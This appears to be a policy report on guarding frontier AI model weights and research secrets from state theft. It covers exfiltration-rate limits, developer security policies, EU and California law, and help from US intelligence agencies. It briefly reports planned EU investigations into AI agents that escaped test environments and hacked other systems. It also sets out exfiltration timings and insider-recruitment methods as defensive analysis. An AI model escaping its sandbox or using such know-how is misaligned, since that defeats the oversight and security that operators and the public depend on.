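| What the thief takes | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second | Chance of going unnoticed at 1 megabit |
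|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days | 6% |
| Compressed copy, 250 gigabytes | 6 hours | 23 days | 49% |
| A quarter of the compressed copy | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 84% |
| Ten pages of research notes | Under a second | Under a second | Nearly 100% |

The compressed copy keeps four bits of each weight instead of sixteen, which RAND says still gives decent performance. The smaller copy is based on RAND's warning that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities in some models, because many models are built from partly separate "experts". RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of its size.

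Even a limit of one megabit per second would let about four full copies of a one-terabyte file leave in a year. For SL4, RAND tentatively proposes that the data leaving each protected group of machines in a year should total no more than about 5 percent of the file's size. For a one-terabyte file, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 13 kilobits per second. At that speed, the full file would take 20 years to copy out, and a version a tenth of the size would take two.

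The limit is difficult to apply because serving customers also requires sending data out. A single server that sends 100 words a second, at six bytes a word, sends about 19 gigabytes a year and stays within the limit. A data centre that counts as one protected group and sends 100,000 words a second would use up its yearly allowance in about a day. The company could set the limit for each server separately, but a thief who controlled several servers could then take a different part of the file from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure, with some considering it extremely useful and easy to accommodate, and others considering it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

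Slowing a theft also helps only if someone is monitoring for it. RAND notes that most state-backed intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a 3 percent daily chance of detection may be too optimistic. An intruder who has tampered with the monitoring may face no chance of detection, which is why RAND wants hardware at SL4 that prevents anyone from editing the logs. A thief could also avoid the network connection by physically removing a drive, or could train a copy on the model's public answers.

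Limiting data transfer speeds is almost useless for protecting algorithmic secrets, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely instead on compartments, dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At their second level, companies informally share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At the third, they label documents by sensitivity and ban personal devices from AI research. At the fourth, they separate the compartments with encryption and restrict foreign travel by staff and where staff may work remotely.

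These restrictions affect far more people than limiting access to the weights does. A developer may sensibly choose different levels of protection for its weights and its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level four and its methods at level two. The company would have to accept that a capable state could probably learn some of its methods. It might accept this risk if it expected to publish them soon or thought its rivals lacked the chips to use them.

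### Where developers stand

An independent test is better evidence that a company protects its weights than a description of the controls it has installed, and either is better than a promise. The public record contains many promises but very few test results.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties security measures to what its models can do. In October 2024 it described the controls it planned for its third safety level, ASL-3, and said many were already in place. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would have tools that did not expose the weights, and fake weights would act as bait for intruders. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding.

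Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires strong protection against most attackers trying to steal model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the standard. Previously it had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and state-compromised. About a week after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company could meet the May 2025 version of ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

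Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company's security must now cover insiders. He adds that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry, including protection against a developer's own chief executive. But the new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now believes that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. Mowshowitz objects that if the industry needs SL4 to be safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough.

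Both arguments have some force. Costly measures such as rebuilding data centres could slow one company while its rivals carried on, and a thief could steal a similar model from a less careful developer. But many measures below SL4 are cheap, and a company that skips them because its rivals do gains very little speed. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework takes a similar approach to Anthropic's, recommending about SL2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

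In the spring of 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took weights. The contractors could use a restricted model but apparently could not copy it, which suggests that Anthropic protected its weights better than it controlled access to its models. But the contractors were not a foreign intelligence service, so the incident provides little evidence about whether the weights would be safe from one.

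Outside assessments mostly grade companies' published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have scored 54 percent. The scores cover all of risk management, not just security, and a company might do more or less than it writes down. The findings about wording are more useful here. Phrases such as "may consider" leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word, and some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear reason.

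There is no comparable public scorecard of how well developers' defences perform against a skilled attacker. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their security tests secret, because those details would help intruders. They could still publish who ran each test, what class of attacker it imitated, and whether the testers reached the weights.

The main effort to make SL5 practical is the SL5 Task Force. Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, described it in *Security* as a group of around 40 people who wanted American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* page now reports more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip suppliers and national security leaders. The group has concentrated on the slowest work, such as building facilities and buying suitable hardware, so that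 SL5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029. It is writing a standard, not certifying that any company meets one.

NIST, the US standards agency, has started work on the same problem. In July 2026 it held a workshop where Thiergart presented an SL5 standard for data centres and a RAND researcher presented one for SL3 (NIST, 2026). The same month, it published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which draws on experience with supercomputers to make voluntary recommendations. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres.

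### How soon others catch up

Stolen weights are worth most while nobody else has a similar model. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), estimated how long that lasts by comparing benchmark scores. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

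Copying the full one-terabyte file out at one megabit per second takes about three months. A thief who started on the model's release day would finish about when a comparable model became free to download. Copying the compressed version would take 23 days, giving the thief about ten weeks' advantage.

The lag matters for a security budget because the harm that better protection prevents is roughly the reduction in the chance of theft, multiplied by the harm a thief could do each month and the number of months before others catch up. Suppose an upgrade cuts the chance that someone steals a model from 20 percent to 5 percent, and a thief could do $1 billion of damage a month. The upgrade prevents $450 million of expected harm if others catch up after three months, and $1.05 billion if they take seven. Nobody knows the true chance or damage, but the formula shows why a hacking model may deserve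 more protection than a general one with the same commercial value.

Security may still be worthwhile when the lag is short. Raschka compared released models, and a thief who took an unreleased one would get a longer lead. Benchmarks can also understate how far a follower trails in practical work. The lag may be short partly because followers copy the leaders' outputs or methods, in which case better protection would lengthen it. A state that steals one model after another also keeps its advantage, even if each model soon loses its value.

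The lag in late 2026 is also a poor guide to decisions about buildings. A data centre designed now may hold the models of 2029, when the gap could be wider or the models more dangerous. IAPS argues that acting now is especially important because operators are building data centres at an unprecedented rate. Thicker walls and separate rooms are much easier to include in a plan than to add to a working site. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before paying for the next, but makes an exception for measures that take years to put in place.

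### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced the new version in February. A company can change such a policy when it becomes inconvenient, and customers or employees may object but usually can't enforce it. Much of the harm from a theft would also fall on other people. In the example above, a company that would bear a tenth of the damage has reason to spend at most $45 million to prevent $450 million of harm. Legal duties are one way to close that gap.

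The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duty also applies to companies that don't sign. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

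The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. The planned investigations concern AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems, so they will not settle how much protection against theft counts as "adequate".

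California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The maximum European fine for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion.

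The two laws also differ on what a company must report after a theft. The European Code requires signatories to tell the AI Office about serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, generally within five days. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign service could therefore steal a model from a Californian company and use it quietly, and the company would not have to report the theft under SB 53.

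Neither SB 53 nor the European law requires a particular RAND level. Another weakness of SB 53 is that a company writes the promise it will be judged on, so its lawyers have a reason to keep it vague. SB 53 still improves on a voluntary policy, because a regulator can act when a company breaks a clear promise. The European duty is stronger on paper, since officials can decide that a company's chosen level is too low. A precise minimum would be easier to enforce than either, but lawmakers would have to keep it up to date, and small firms would find it hardest to meet.

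### The case for military-grade security

Some people want frontier developers to have the kind of protection that armed forces give to weapons secrets, because of who might attack them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier data centres hold an unprecedented concentration of value and must expect attacks from capable states and sophisticated insiders. If that is right, a defence designed for criminals is inadequate however well a company runs it. Companies also can't provide all of this protection alone, because they lack classified threat intelligence and a government's power to vet staff. Gekker and colleagues add that some measures will need public money, since no single company could justify them commercially.

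The main argument against such security is that it would hinder research. At the highest level of security for algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work on the protected methods. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a serious handicap because researchers in this field often combine ideas from several areas. Some skilled people would refuse to work this way, and a rival might hire them.

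Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted some specialists who wanted very strong security and others who stressed its expense. Most on both sides accepted that it would be expensive and that stopping a state would require it, but they disagreed over whether the secrets were worth it. Views also varied by professional background. Several people from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the value of shielded rooms and soundproofing, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential.

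The evidence on how quickly free models catch up with commercial ones suggests that few models need SL5 protection at present. If a free model will match a commercial one within a few months, a developer gains little by guarding the commercial one so heavily. The argument for SL5 is much stronger for an unreleased model with a dangerous ability that no other model has, or for one that a government uses in secret. A developer could keep such models in a small SL5 facility and run its ordinary products at SL3 or SL4.

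However, the models of 2028 or 2029 may be dangerous enough to need SL5 from the day training begins. A company can prepare by reserving secure sites and ordering suitable hardware, without yet requiring its researchers to follow SL5 rules. If the danger turns out to be smaller than expected, the company will only have spent more than it needed to on sites and hardware. But if the danger is real and the company hasn't prepared, it will have to delay training or train the model at a site that a state can break into.

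## What intelligence and cyber agencies can give developers

To stop state hackers, a developer needs help from agencies that can collect information it can't. With the right legal authority, agencies can tap a foreign service's communications and make an internet provider hand over a customer's records. A developer can't lawfully do either, though it can hire former intelligence officers and pay outsiders to test its network by attacking it. The agencies' help is useful only if it arrives in time and somebody at the company can act on it.

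### Warnings and who may read them

A classified warning can tell a developer which foreign service is targeting it, what the service wants and how it plans to get in. Private security firms can rarely offer this before an attack, because the information comes from intercepted messages or informants. An agency can give such a warning only if it has been watching the right service and realises that the company needs to know. Vague warnings are much less useful. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes NSA's statement that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies. That statement might persuade a board to raise its security budget, but engineers couldn't act on it.

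The developer also needs staff who are allowed to read the warning. The government has to sponsor each person's security clearance and investigate their background, which can take months. Cleared staff normally read the most sensitive material in a specially secured room. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advise developers to consider which clearances their staff will need for the government's classified model tests.

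Clearances solve only part of the problem, because people who hold them can't share classified information with colleagues who don't. A security chief who has read that a foreign intelligence service holds a contractor's password may have to describe the password change as routine, and engineers who believe that may leave it until next week. Clearances also go almost entirely to US citizens, while frontier developers hire from around the world.

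An agency can share intelligence with people who lack security clearances by removing everything that would reveal its source and releasing only technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the hackers use and the digital fingerprints of their malicious files. A security team can load these into its monitoring software within minutes, and the agency can send the same list to every developer, cloud company and supplier at once.

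But hackers can easily change an address, especially if they work through the networks of hijacked home routers that Britain's cyber agency has described. Descriptions of how a group behaves stay useful for longer. An agency might report that the group logs in through a supplier's support account and then moves to the backup server. Searching for behaviour like that takes more skill than blocking an address. Companies may also give an indicator low priority if nobody can explain why it matters.

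### Tests, incidents and investigations

Agencies can also look for weaknesses before an attack. Government specialists can review a company's systems and procedures (a security assessment) or try to break in as a foreign service would (a red-team exercise). They may know methods that private testers have never seen, and their findings could supply some of the missing evidence on how well developers' defences work.

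Assessments are also intrusive. The testers need deep access, and their report lists ways to break in, so the agency must protect it. The company still has to fix the flaws they find. According to the former researcher who spoke to Gladstone, OpenAI was slow to fix two serious ones.

After a break-in, an agency can send people to help find the intruder, preserve evidence and work out what was stolen. Both sides should agree beforehand who may copy logs, which systems are off limits and who decides when to disconnect. They may well disagree about disconnecting, because the company wants the intruder out while the agency may want to watch for a few days to learn what else the intruder has reached. Joint response also requires the company to ask for help, which OpenAI did not do after the 2023 forum breach.

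FBI investigators can get court orders for account and payment records, compare one company's intruder with those at other victims, and interview witnesses. This may reveal who was behind a theft, which a company can seldom work out from its own logs. The company must have kept those logs, though, and it may wait months while agents tell it very little. An investigation usually comes too late to prevent the theft that prompted it, but it can expose a method or an accomplice before the next theft.

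A named contact is the cheapest help an agency can offer. FBI field offices handle much of the bureau's outreach, and their agents can get to know the security chiefs of local companies. A good contact can tell an odd email from a serious approach and knows whom to ask at NSA. Feith told Congress that a founder who faces a suspicious foreign approach should know whom to call and get useful help when he does. This fails if the agent moves to other work and nobody takes over, or if the contact has no influence over the agency that holds the information.

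### Following one warning

Suppose the NSA reads a foreign intelligence service's internal messages and learns that the service has broken into a company that maintains server software for data centres. A frontier developer is one of the company's customers. The table shows how the warning would reach the developer, using invented but fairly optimistic times.

| Step | What has to happen | Where it can stall | Days |
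|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the danger | An analyst connects the supplier with the developer | Their contract is private, and nobody at NSA knows about it | 2 |
| Decide to warn | The officials who control the source agree to use its information | They fear the foreign service will work out how NSA knew | 3 |
| Write a version for the company | Officials remove signs of the source but keep enough detail to act on | They also remove the supplier's name, leaving nothing useful | 2 |
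| Reach the right person | NSA or the FBI finds someone who can order changes | The company has no named contact, or nobody with a clearance | 1 |
| Act | The developer limits the supplier's access, changes passwords and searches its logs | Engineers who don't know the reason postpone the work | 2 |

The whole process, up to the developer acting on the warning, takes ten days. If the intruder is already copying a one-terabyte weights file at 100 megabits per second when it begins, the copy is finished after 22 hours and the warning comes too late to stop it. At one megabit per second, the intruder has only about a tenth of the file when the developer acts. Government warnings are therefore most useful to developers that have already limited how fast data can leave their networks.

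The agency also has to choose whom to tell. The supplier can remove the intruder, but it may be a small firm with no security-cleared staff, and it may prefer not to tell its customers. If the agency tells only the developer, the supplier's other customers stay exposed. If the developer then cut the connection immediately, the foreign service would guess that someone had noticed. The developer could instead disguise the change as a scheduled update for all its suppliers, but that would take longer.

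The officials who control a source have to weigh the theft a warning might prevent against the risk of losing the source. Suppose a warning has a 40 percent chance of preventing $500 million of harm and a 10 percent chance of exposing a source worth $1 billion to the government. The expected benefit is $200 million and the expected cost is $100 million, so they should warn the company. If the company is slow and careless with secrets, the chance of prevention might fall to 20 percent and the chance of exposure rise to 15 percent. The expected benefit would then be $100 million and the expected cost $150 million, so they should keep quiet. Nobody can value a source this exactly, but the example shows why a developer that acts quickly and discreetly can expect more warnings.

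A developer could shorten the first step by giving the agency a list of its most important suppliers. The list would also be useful to spies, so the developer and the agency would both need to protect it.

### Policy from 2024 to 2026

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (October 2024) made it US policy to protect the AI industry from foreign intelligence threats and to give companies government assistance where necessary. It gave officials 90 days to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities, which guide what spies and analysts work on, so that agencies could better detect such threats. The intelligence director's office (ODNI) had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them, which would have helped the analyst in the example above.

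Both deadlines, 22 January and 22 April 2025, fell after Biden left office. If officials completed the work, the results do not appear to be public. President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on his decision described the memorandum as outdated and criticised "ideological mandates".

Trump's own first contribution was the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July of that year. It contains one recommendation specifically about protecting developers, which is that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, together with the Commerce Department's AI centre, should help leading developers guard against hackers and insiders. Several others could help indirectly:

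- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre through which operators of critical infrastructure share information about threats to AI. Antitrust law may limit what competing developers can share in such a body.
- Agencies should pass on the AI vulnerabilities they know about to private companies.
- Incident response teams should prepare for AI systems, including the portable equipment they take to a victim's site.
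- Defence, intelligence and standards officials should write technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

The plan remains administration policy, but it sets no deadlines for its recommendations and creates no right to assistance. The clearest result for developers so far is NIST's voluntary draft guidance on data-centre security.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), names protecting American intellectual property from theft as a policy goal, but its instructions mostly concern the use of AI models for hacking and cyber defence. Trump gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 30 days to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. AI developers would benefit as other companies would, since foreign hackers exploit the same flaws.

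He also gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for early government access. NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order rules out using the scheme to require licences for new models.

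The order still applies, and the testing scheme has begun. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that NSA had taken a key role in it, although the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Early access can help protect a developer against theft by giving it regular contact with NSA, but it also adds risk because more people can reach an unreleased model. The order makes access subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but does not set the terms. Morgan Lewis advises companies to check what officials may do with shared information, and for how long.

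Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum that offers developers more direct help. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and NSA's director to build partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. They had 120 days, until 3 October. The partnerships may cover:

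- threat intelligence
- joint test attacks on AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't do alone
- the physical and cyber security of data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

This list includes much of what developers need, but agencies may choose what to offer and companies may decline it. Trump did not name the FBI among the agencies responsible for the partnerships, though a developer would need it for most investigations. He told agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable", but did not give developers a single contact.

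Biden's memorandum aimed to make agencies better at detecting foreign spying on American AI, while Trump's told the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting intelligence on foreign AI technologies and policies that threaten the United States. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may cover foreign spying on American companies.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, reported on 8 December that NSA was working with developers. The article confirms this cooperation but doesn't show how many useful warnings companies receive or whether those warnings have stopped any thefts.

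### NSA's centre and the playbook

NSA runs its partnerships through its AI Security Center, which it now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center. The centre works with industry, universities and other agencies to find and counter vulnerabilities in AI and to promote good security practice. Because it belongs to an intelligence agency, it can base its advice on what NSA learns about foreign hackers. It also has a firmer legal basis than most of these initiatives because, as Lawfare notes, Congress wrote it into law in the defence act for 2025.

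In June 2025 Representative Darin LaHood introduced a bill that would have required NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook". According to Congress.wiki (2025), the playbook would have identified weak points in advanced data centres and at leading developers, and the assets that would do the most harm if stolen. NSA would also have considered when security might need heavy government involvement, including how the government could build its own highly secure AI systems. Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young sponsored a Senate version. SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* describes it as covering the theft of model weights, insider threats and cyber espionage.

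Neither bill appears to have become law on its own, but Congress enacted much of what they proposed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires NSA to develop security guidance to defend AI from theft by hostile states. NSA must identify vulnerabilities, work out which parts of the supply chain or development process would help an adversary most, and set out ways to detect, respond to and recover from attacks. The section leaves out the plan for government-run systems.

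NSA must publish the guidance and share it with companies and researchers as its director sees fit, but Congress set no deadline and allowed a classified version. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether NSA has finished. Developers don't have to follow the guidance, but it could be very useful if NSA explains which defences have failed against real intelligence services, especially for a smaller company that can't afford to hire former state hackers.

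### Feith's threshold for offering help

Feith thinks the government should begin helping before a company becomes an obvious target. A firm that few officials had heard of six months earlier may become worth spying on because its prototype starts to work or its new material becomes essential for missiles. He calls this crossing a "counterintelligence threshold". He proposes that the intelligence agencies, working with the FBI and several departments, look for companies at this point and study how China is trying to reach them.

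A company past the threshold would be offered threat intelligence, a designated contact, voluntary security assessments, cyber assistance and advice on insiders and foreign investors. Feith does not want to turn every promising start-up into a classified defence contractor, so stronger duties would come later, if the company received classified information, sensitive contracts or other access to government. Part of this second stage already exists for military suppliers. According to Lawfare, the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to write cyber and physical security standards for AI, which will become conditions of relevant contracts.

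Feith proposes a firmer bargain for frontier developers, which have presumably already crossed any sensible threshold. The government would provide classified intelligence, help with vetting and investigations, and coordinate rapidly with developers after an incident. In return, developers would meet "serious standards" for privileged access, monitoring, outside suppliers and incident response. Feith does not say how strict the standards should be or who would enforce them. His threshold for start-ups matters more for the companies around the developers, such as chip designers, data-centre suppliers and small research firms with one valuable method.

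Officials would need a workable test for which companies qualify for protection. The government could use the "covered frontier model" designation for some AI companies, but the NSA bases it on a model's hacking ability, so a firm with a cheaper training method or a better chip would not qualify. A revenue test would miss young companies, and having experts judge each firm would take time and invite lobbying. Officials would also have to keep the list of protected companies secret, because foreign spies could use it to learn which firms the government considered important.

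The number of companies affects what kind of help is realistic. If 300 companies crossed the threshold and each contact officer looked after 15 of them, the government would need 20 officers. If four specialists also spent three weeks a year assessing each company, the assessments would take 3,600 weeks of specialists' time a year, or about 80 full-time staff. The government could offer a contact to nearly every company that wanted one, but would have to reserve assessments for the most important companies.

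### Too few people to help

The agencies have been losing the people this work needs. Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026) reports NPR's finding that counterintelligence squads in many of the FBI's 56 field offices have only 50 to 60 percent of their posts filled. Several offices have half as many squads as before. These figures come from five anonymous sources, not an official count. The sources agree that local chiefs are leaving counterintelligence posts empty and moving staff to violent crime and immigration as the bureau shifts its focus to those areas.

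Two people familiar with the matter told NPR that the FBI had lost more than 1,500 special agents since Trump returned to office and had over 650 fewer than in January 2025. The difference suggests it has replaced more than half of those who left, but a new agent can't immediately do the work of one who spent years learning how a foreign service works. Losing counterintelligence analysts also makes it harder to open investigations and interpret evidence.

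The FBI disputes that its work has suffered. In March it told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had a "robust counterintelligence operation" and had made 35 percent more counterintelligence arrests in 2025. The arrests are evidence of continued activity, but many of the cases probably began before the staff left. Outreach to companies produces few arrests, so a field office judged by its arrests might cut outreach first.

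Other agencies a developer might rely on have had similar losses. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ODNI had little more than half the staff it had when Trump took office. An earlier reorganisation had cut the leadership of its counterintelligence centre from six senior officials to one acting director, according to a former official quoted by Defense One (2025). NSA was ordered to cut 1,500 to 2,000 civilian posts, about 8 percent of its civilian staff, according to The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles*. The Justice Department's lawyers take espionage cases to court, and people familiar with the matter told CNN that many offices in its National Security Division had lost at least half their employees.

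CISA has trouble with its standing in Washington as well as its resources. Trump's June order gave it a role in the clearinghouse, the model tests and the defence of civilian agencies, but by October Geller had found no sign of it in the White House's AI task force. This especially hurts developers that would rather work with a cyber agency that doesn't spy.

Hiring more people will take time. Responding to the June order, O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned that hiring and clearances move "at the speed of bureaucracy", and recommended a reserve of experts who already hold clearances (Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*). Three days later, Trump ordered work to begin on a reserve of AI experts from outside government, but did not say that they should get clearances in advance. The reserve will be much less useful if its members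 have to wait for background checks during a crisis.

Because agencies have so few people, they can more easily expand help that many companies can share. One analyst can write a declassified bulletin for a hundred companies, but an investigator or trusted contact can handle only a few. The shortage will therefore hurt most when a developer needs someone who knows its systems and staff.

### Why a company might not call

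Even a well-staffed agency can't help a developer that is afraid to speak to it. A company that reports a break-in may worry that regulators, shareholders or people suing it will get the details. An assessment might also show that the company has broken its own published security framework, and California can fine it for that. Officials could reduce this fear by promising in writing not to pass on what they learn for use in enforcement, except in cases such as deliberate concealment. Regulators would then lose some useful evidence, so a company should still have to make any report the law requires.

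Refusing help may also put a developer at a disadvantage. Levi and colleagues expect no penalties for companies that stay out of the June order's testing scheme, but say these companies may find it harder to win contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Ropes & Gray (2026) likewise describes the scheme as voluntary "in form". If security help depends on sharing an unreleased model, a developer that most needs protection might avoid asking for it.

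In NSPM-11, Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies it sets out (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as sharing threat intelligence, but they must report each one to the White House. A developer in a dispute with the administration could still get help under such an exception, but it couldn't be sure how long the help would last.

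NSA also has its own interests. It wants access to all AI models. In December, it did not say whether it had asked developers to pause or narrow their cryptography research, as press reports that week had claimed. Such a request could have good security reasons. But a company that depends on NSA for warnings may find it hard to refuse its other requests, so the terms of protection should be separate from any agreement about models or research.

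Employees have different reasons to be wary, because a government that helps a developer vet its staff may collect details about the finances, families and foreign contacts of people who never applied for a government job. NSPM-11 does not specify whom agencies may check, how long they may keep the results or how someone could challenge a mistake. The privacy group EPIC similarly argues that the memorandum as a whole gives agencies little information on how to respect civil liberties when they use AI. A developer could limit government checks to the few jobs with access to weights or the most sensitive methods, tell staff what the checks involve, and make the final employment decisions itself.

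## Managing insider risk without treating nationality as guilt

Most employees of AI companies will never go through a government background investigation, so guarding against insiders is mainly the company's job. Developers employ many researchers born in countries such as China and Iran, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. Treating them as suspects because of their origin is usually unlawful and a poor way to find spies.

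### How foreign services approach staff

Online approaches have largely replaced the methods of spy films, according to Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division. In a video summarised by the law firm Steptoe, he describes foreign officers using AI-generated personas and sham consulting companies to offer people paid work. The recruiter may begin by asking for a research paper and only later ask for company secrets. For instance, the recruiter might pay an AI researcher to summarise published work on training, then to say which methods look promising, and finally to explain what their own employer has tried. By then the recruiter can also threaten to tell the employer about the earlier payments.

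Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, mostly from American military and government staff with security clearances. He looked for people who were short of money or unhappy at work, and paid some of them to write reports.

A job interview can also draw out confidential information, because a candidate who wants the job has a reason to explain how they solved a hard problem at their last company. Ordinary rivals ask such questions too, so the questions alone are weak evidence of spying. Talent programmes, which offer researchers money or a laboratory in return for working in a country, are not illegal in themselves. The danger comes from contracts that oblige a researcher to bring technology with them or to hide the arrangement from their employer.

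Personal relationships take longer to develop, and an employer can't easily ask about them. A friend or partner who works for a foreign intelligence service may never need to request a document, because they will hear about travel plans, office quarrels and technical problems anyway.

Foreign officials can also put pressure on an employee's relatives. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, so an official can present a request to someone's parents as a legal duty. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to make a New Jersey resident return to China. The organisers had flown in his elderly father to persuade him. The campaign was not about technology, but a foreign service could use the same method on an engineer. An employee under this kind of pressure is a victim, and is more likely to ask their company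 for help if it treats them that way.

### Screening before hiring

A developer can check an applicant's identity, qualifications, work history and, within limits, criminal record. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the developer needs the applicant's written permission before it buys a background report. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, it must show them the report so they can point out mistakes, such as a conviction that belongs to someone with the same name.

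The Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids them to reject citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Both laws make exceptions for certain government security requirements, such as a clearance, but not for a company's own rules. A developer may therefore ask about foreign contracts when hiring for jobs with access to model weights, but it must ask every applicant, not only those with Chinese names.

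The government can search intelligence records that no commercial firm can see. Trump's June memorandum allows agencies to help willing companies vet their staff, but does not specify how. Agencies normally begin a full clearance investigation only for people who need classified information. A name check would be a quicker option. With the applicant's consent, the developer would send identifying details to an agency, which would reply whether it had a concern.

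An agency that raises a concern after a name check may be unable to explain it without revealing a source. The Privacy Act also restricts what agencies may disclose about citizens and permanent residents. Someone refused a clearance usually gets written reasons and can appeal, but an applicant who fails a name check might lose the job without ever learning why. Developers should therefore look into any warning themselves before acting on it.

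### Remote workers with false identities

For remote jobs, the main problem may be verifying the applicant's identity. North Korean workers have applied under stolen American identities and had the company's laptop sent to an accomplice in the United States. The accomplice keeps the laptop on and connected so that the worker can control it from abroad while the company's logs show an ordinary American IP address.

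The Justice Department said in June 2025 that a worker in such a scheme had copied files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, though not frontier models. Some of the files contained technical data under military export controls. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its model Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the job, so employers can no longer count on poor skills to expose an impostor.

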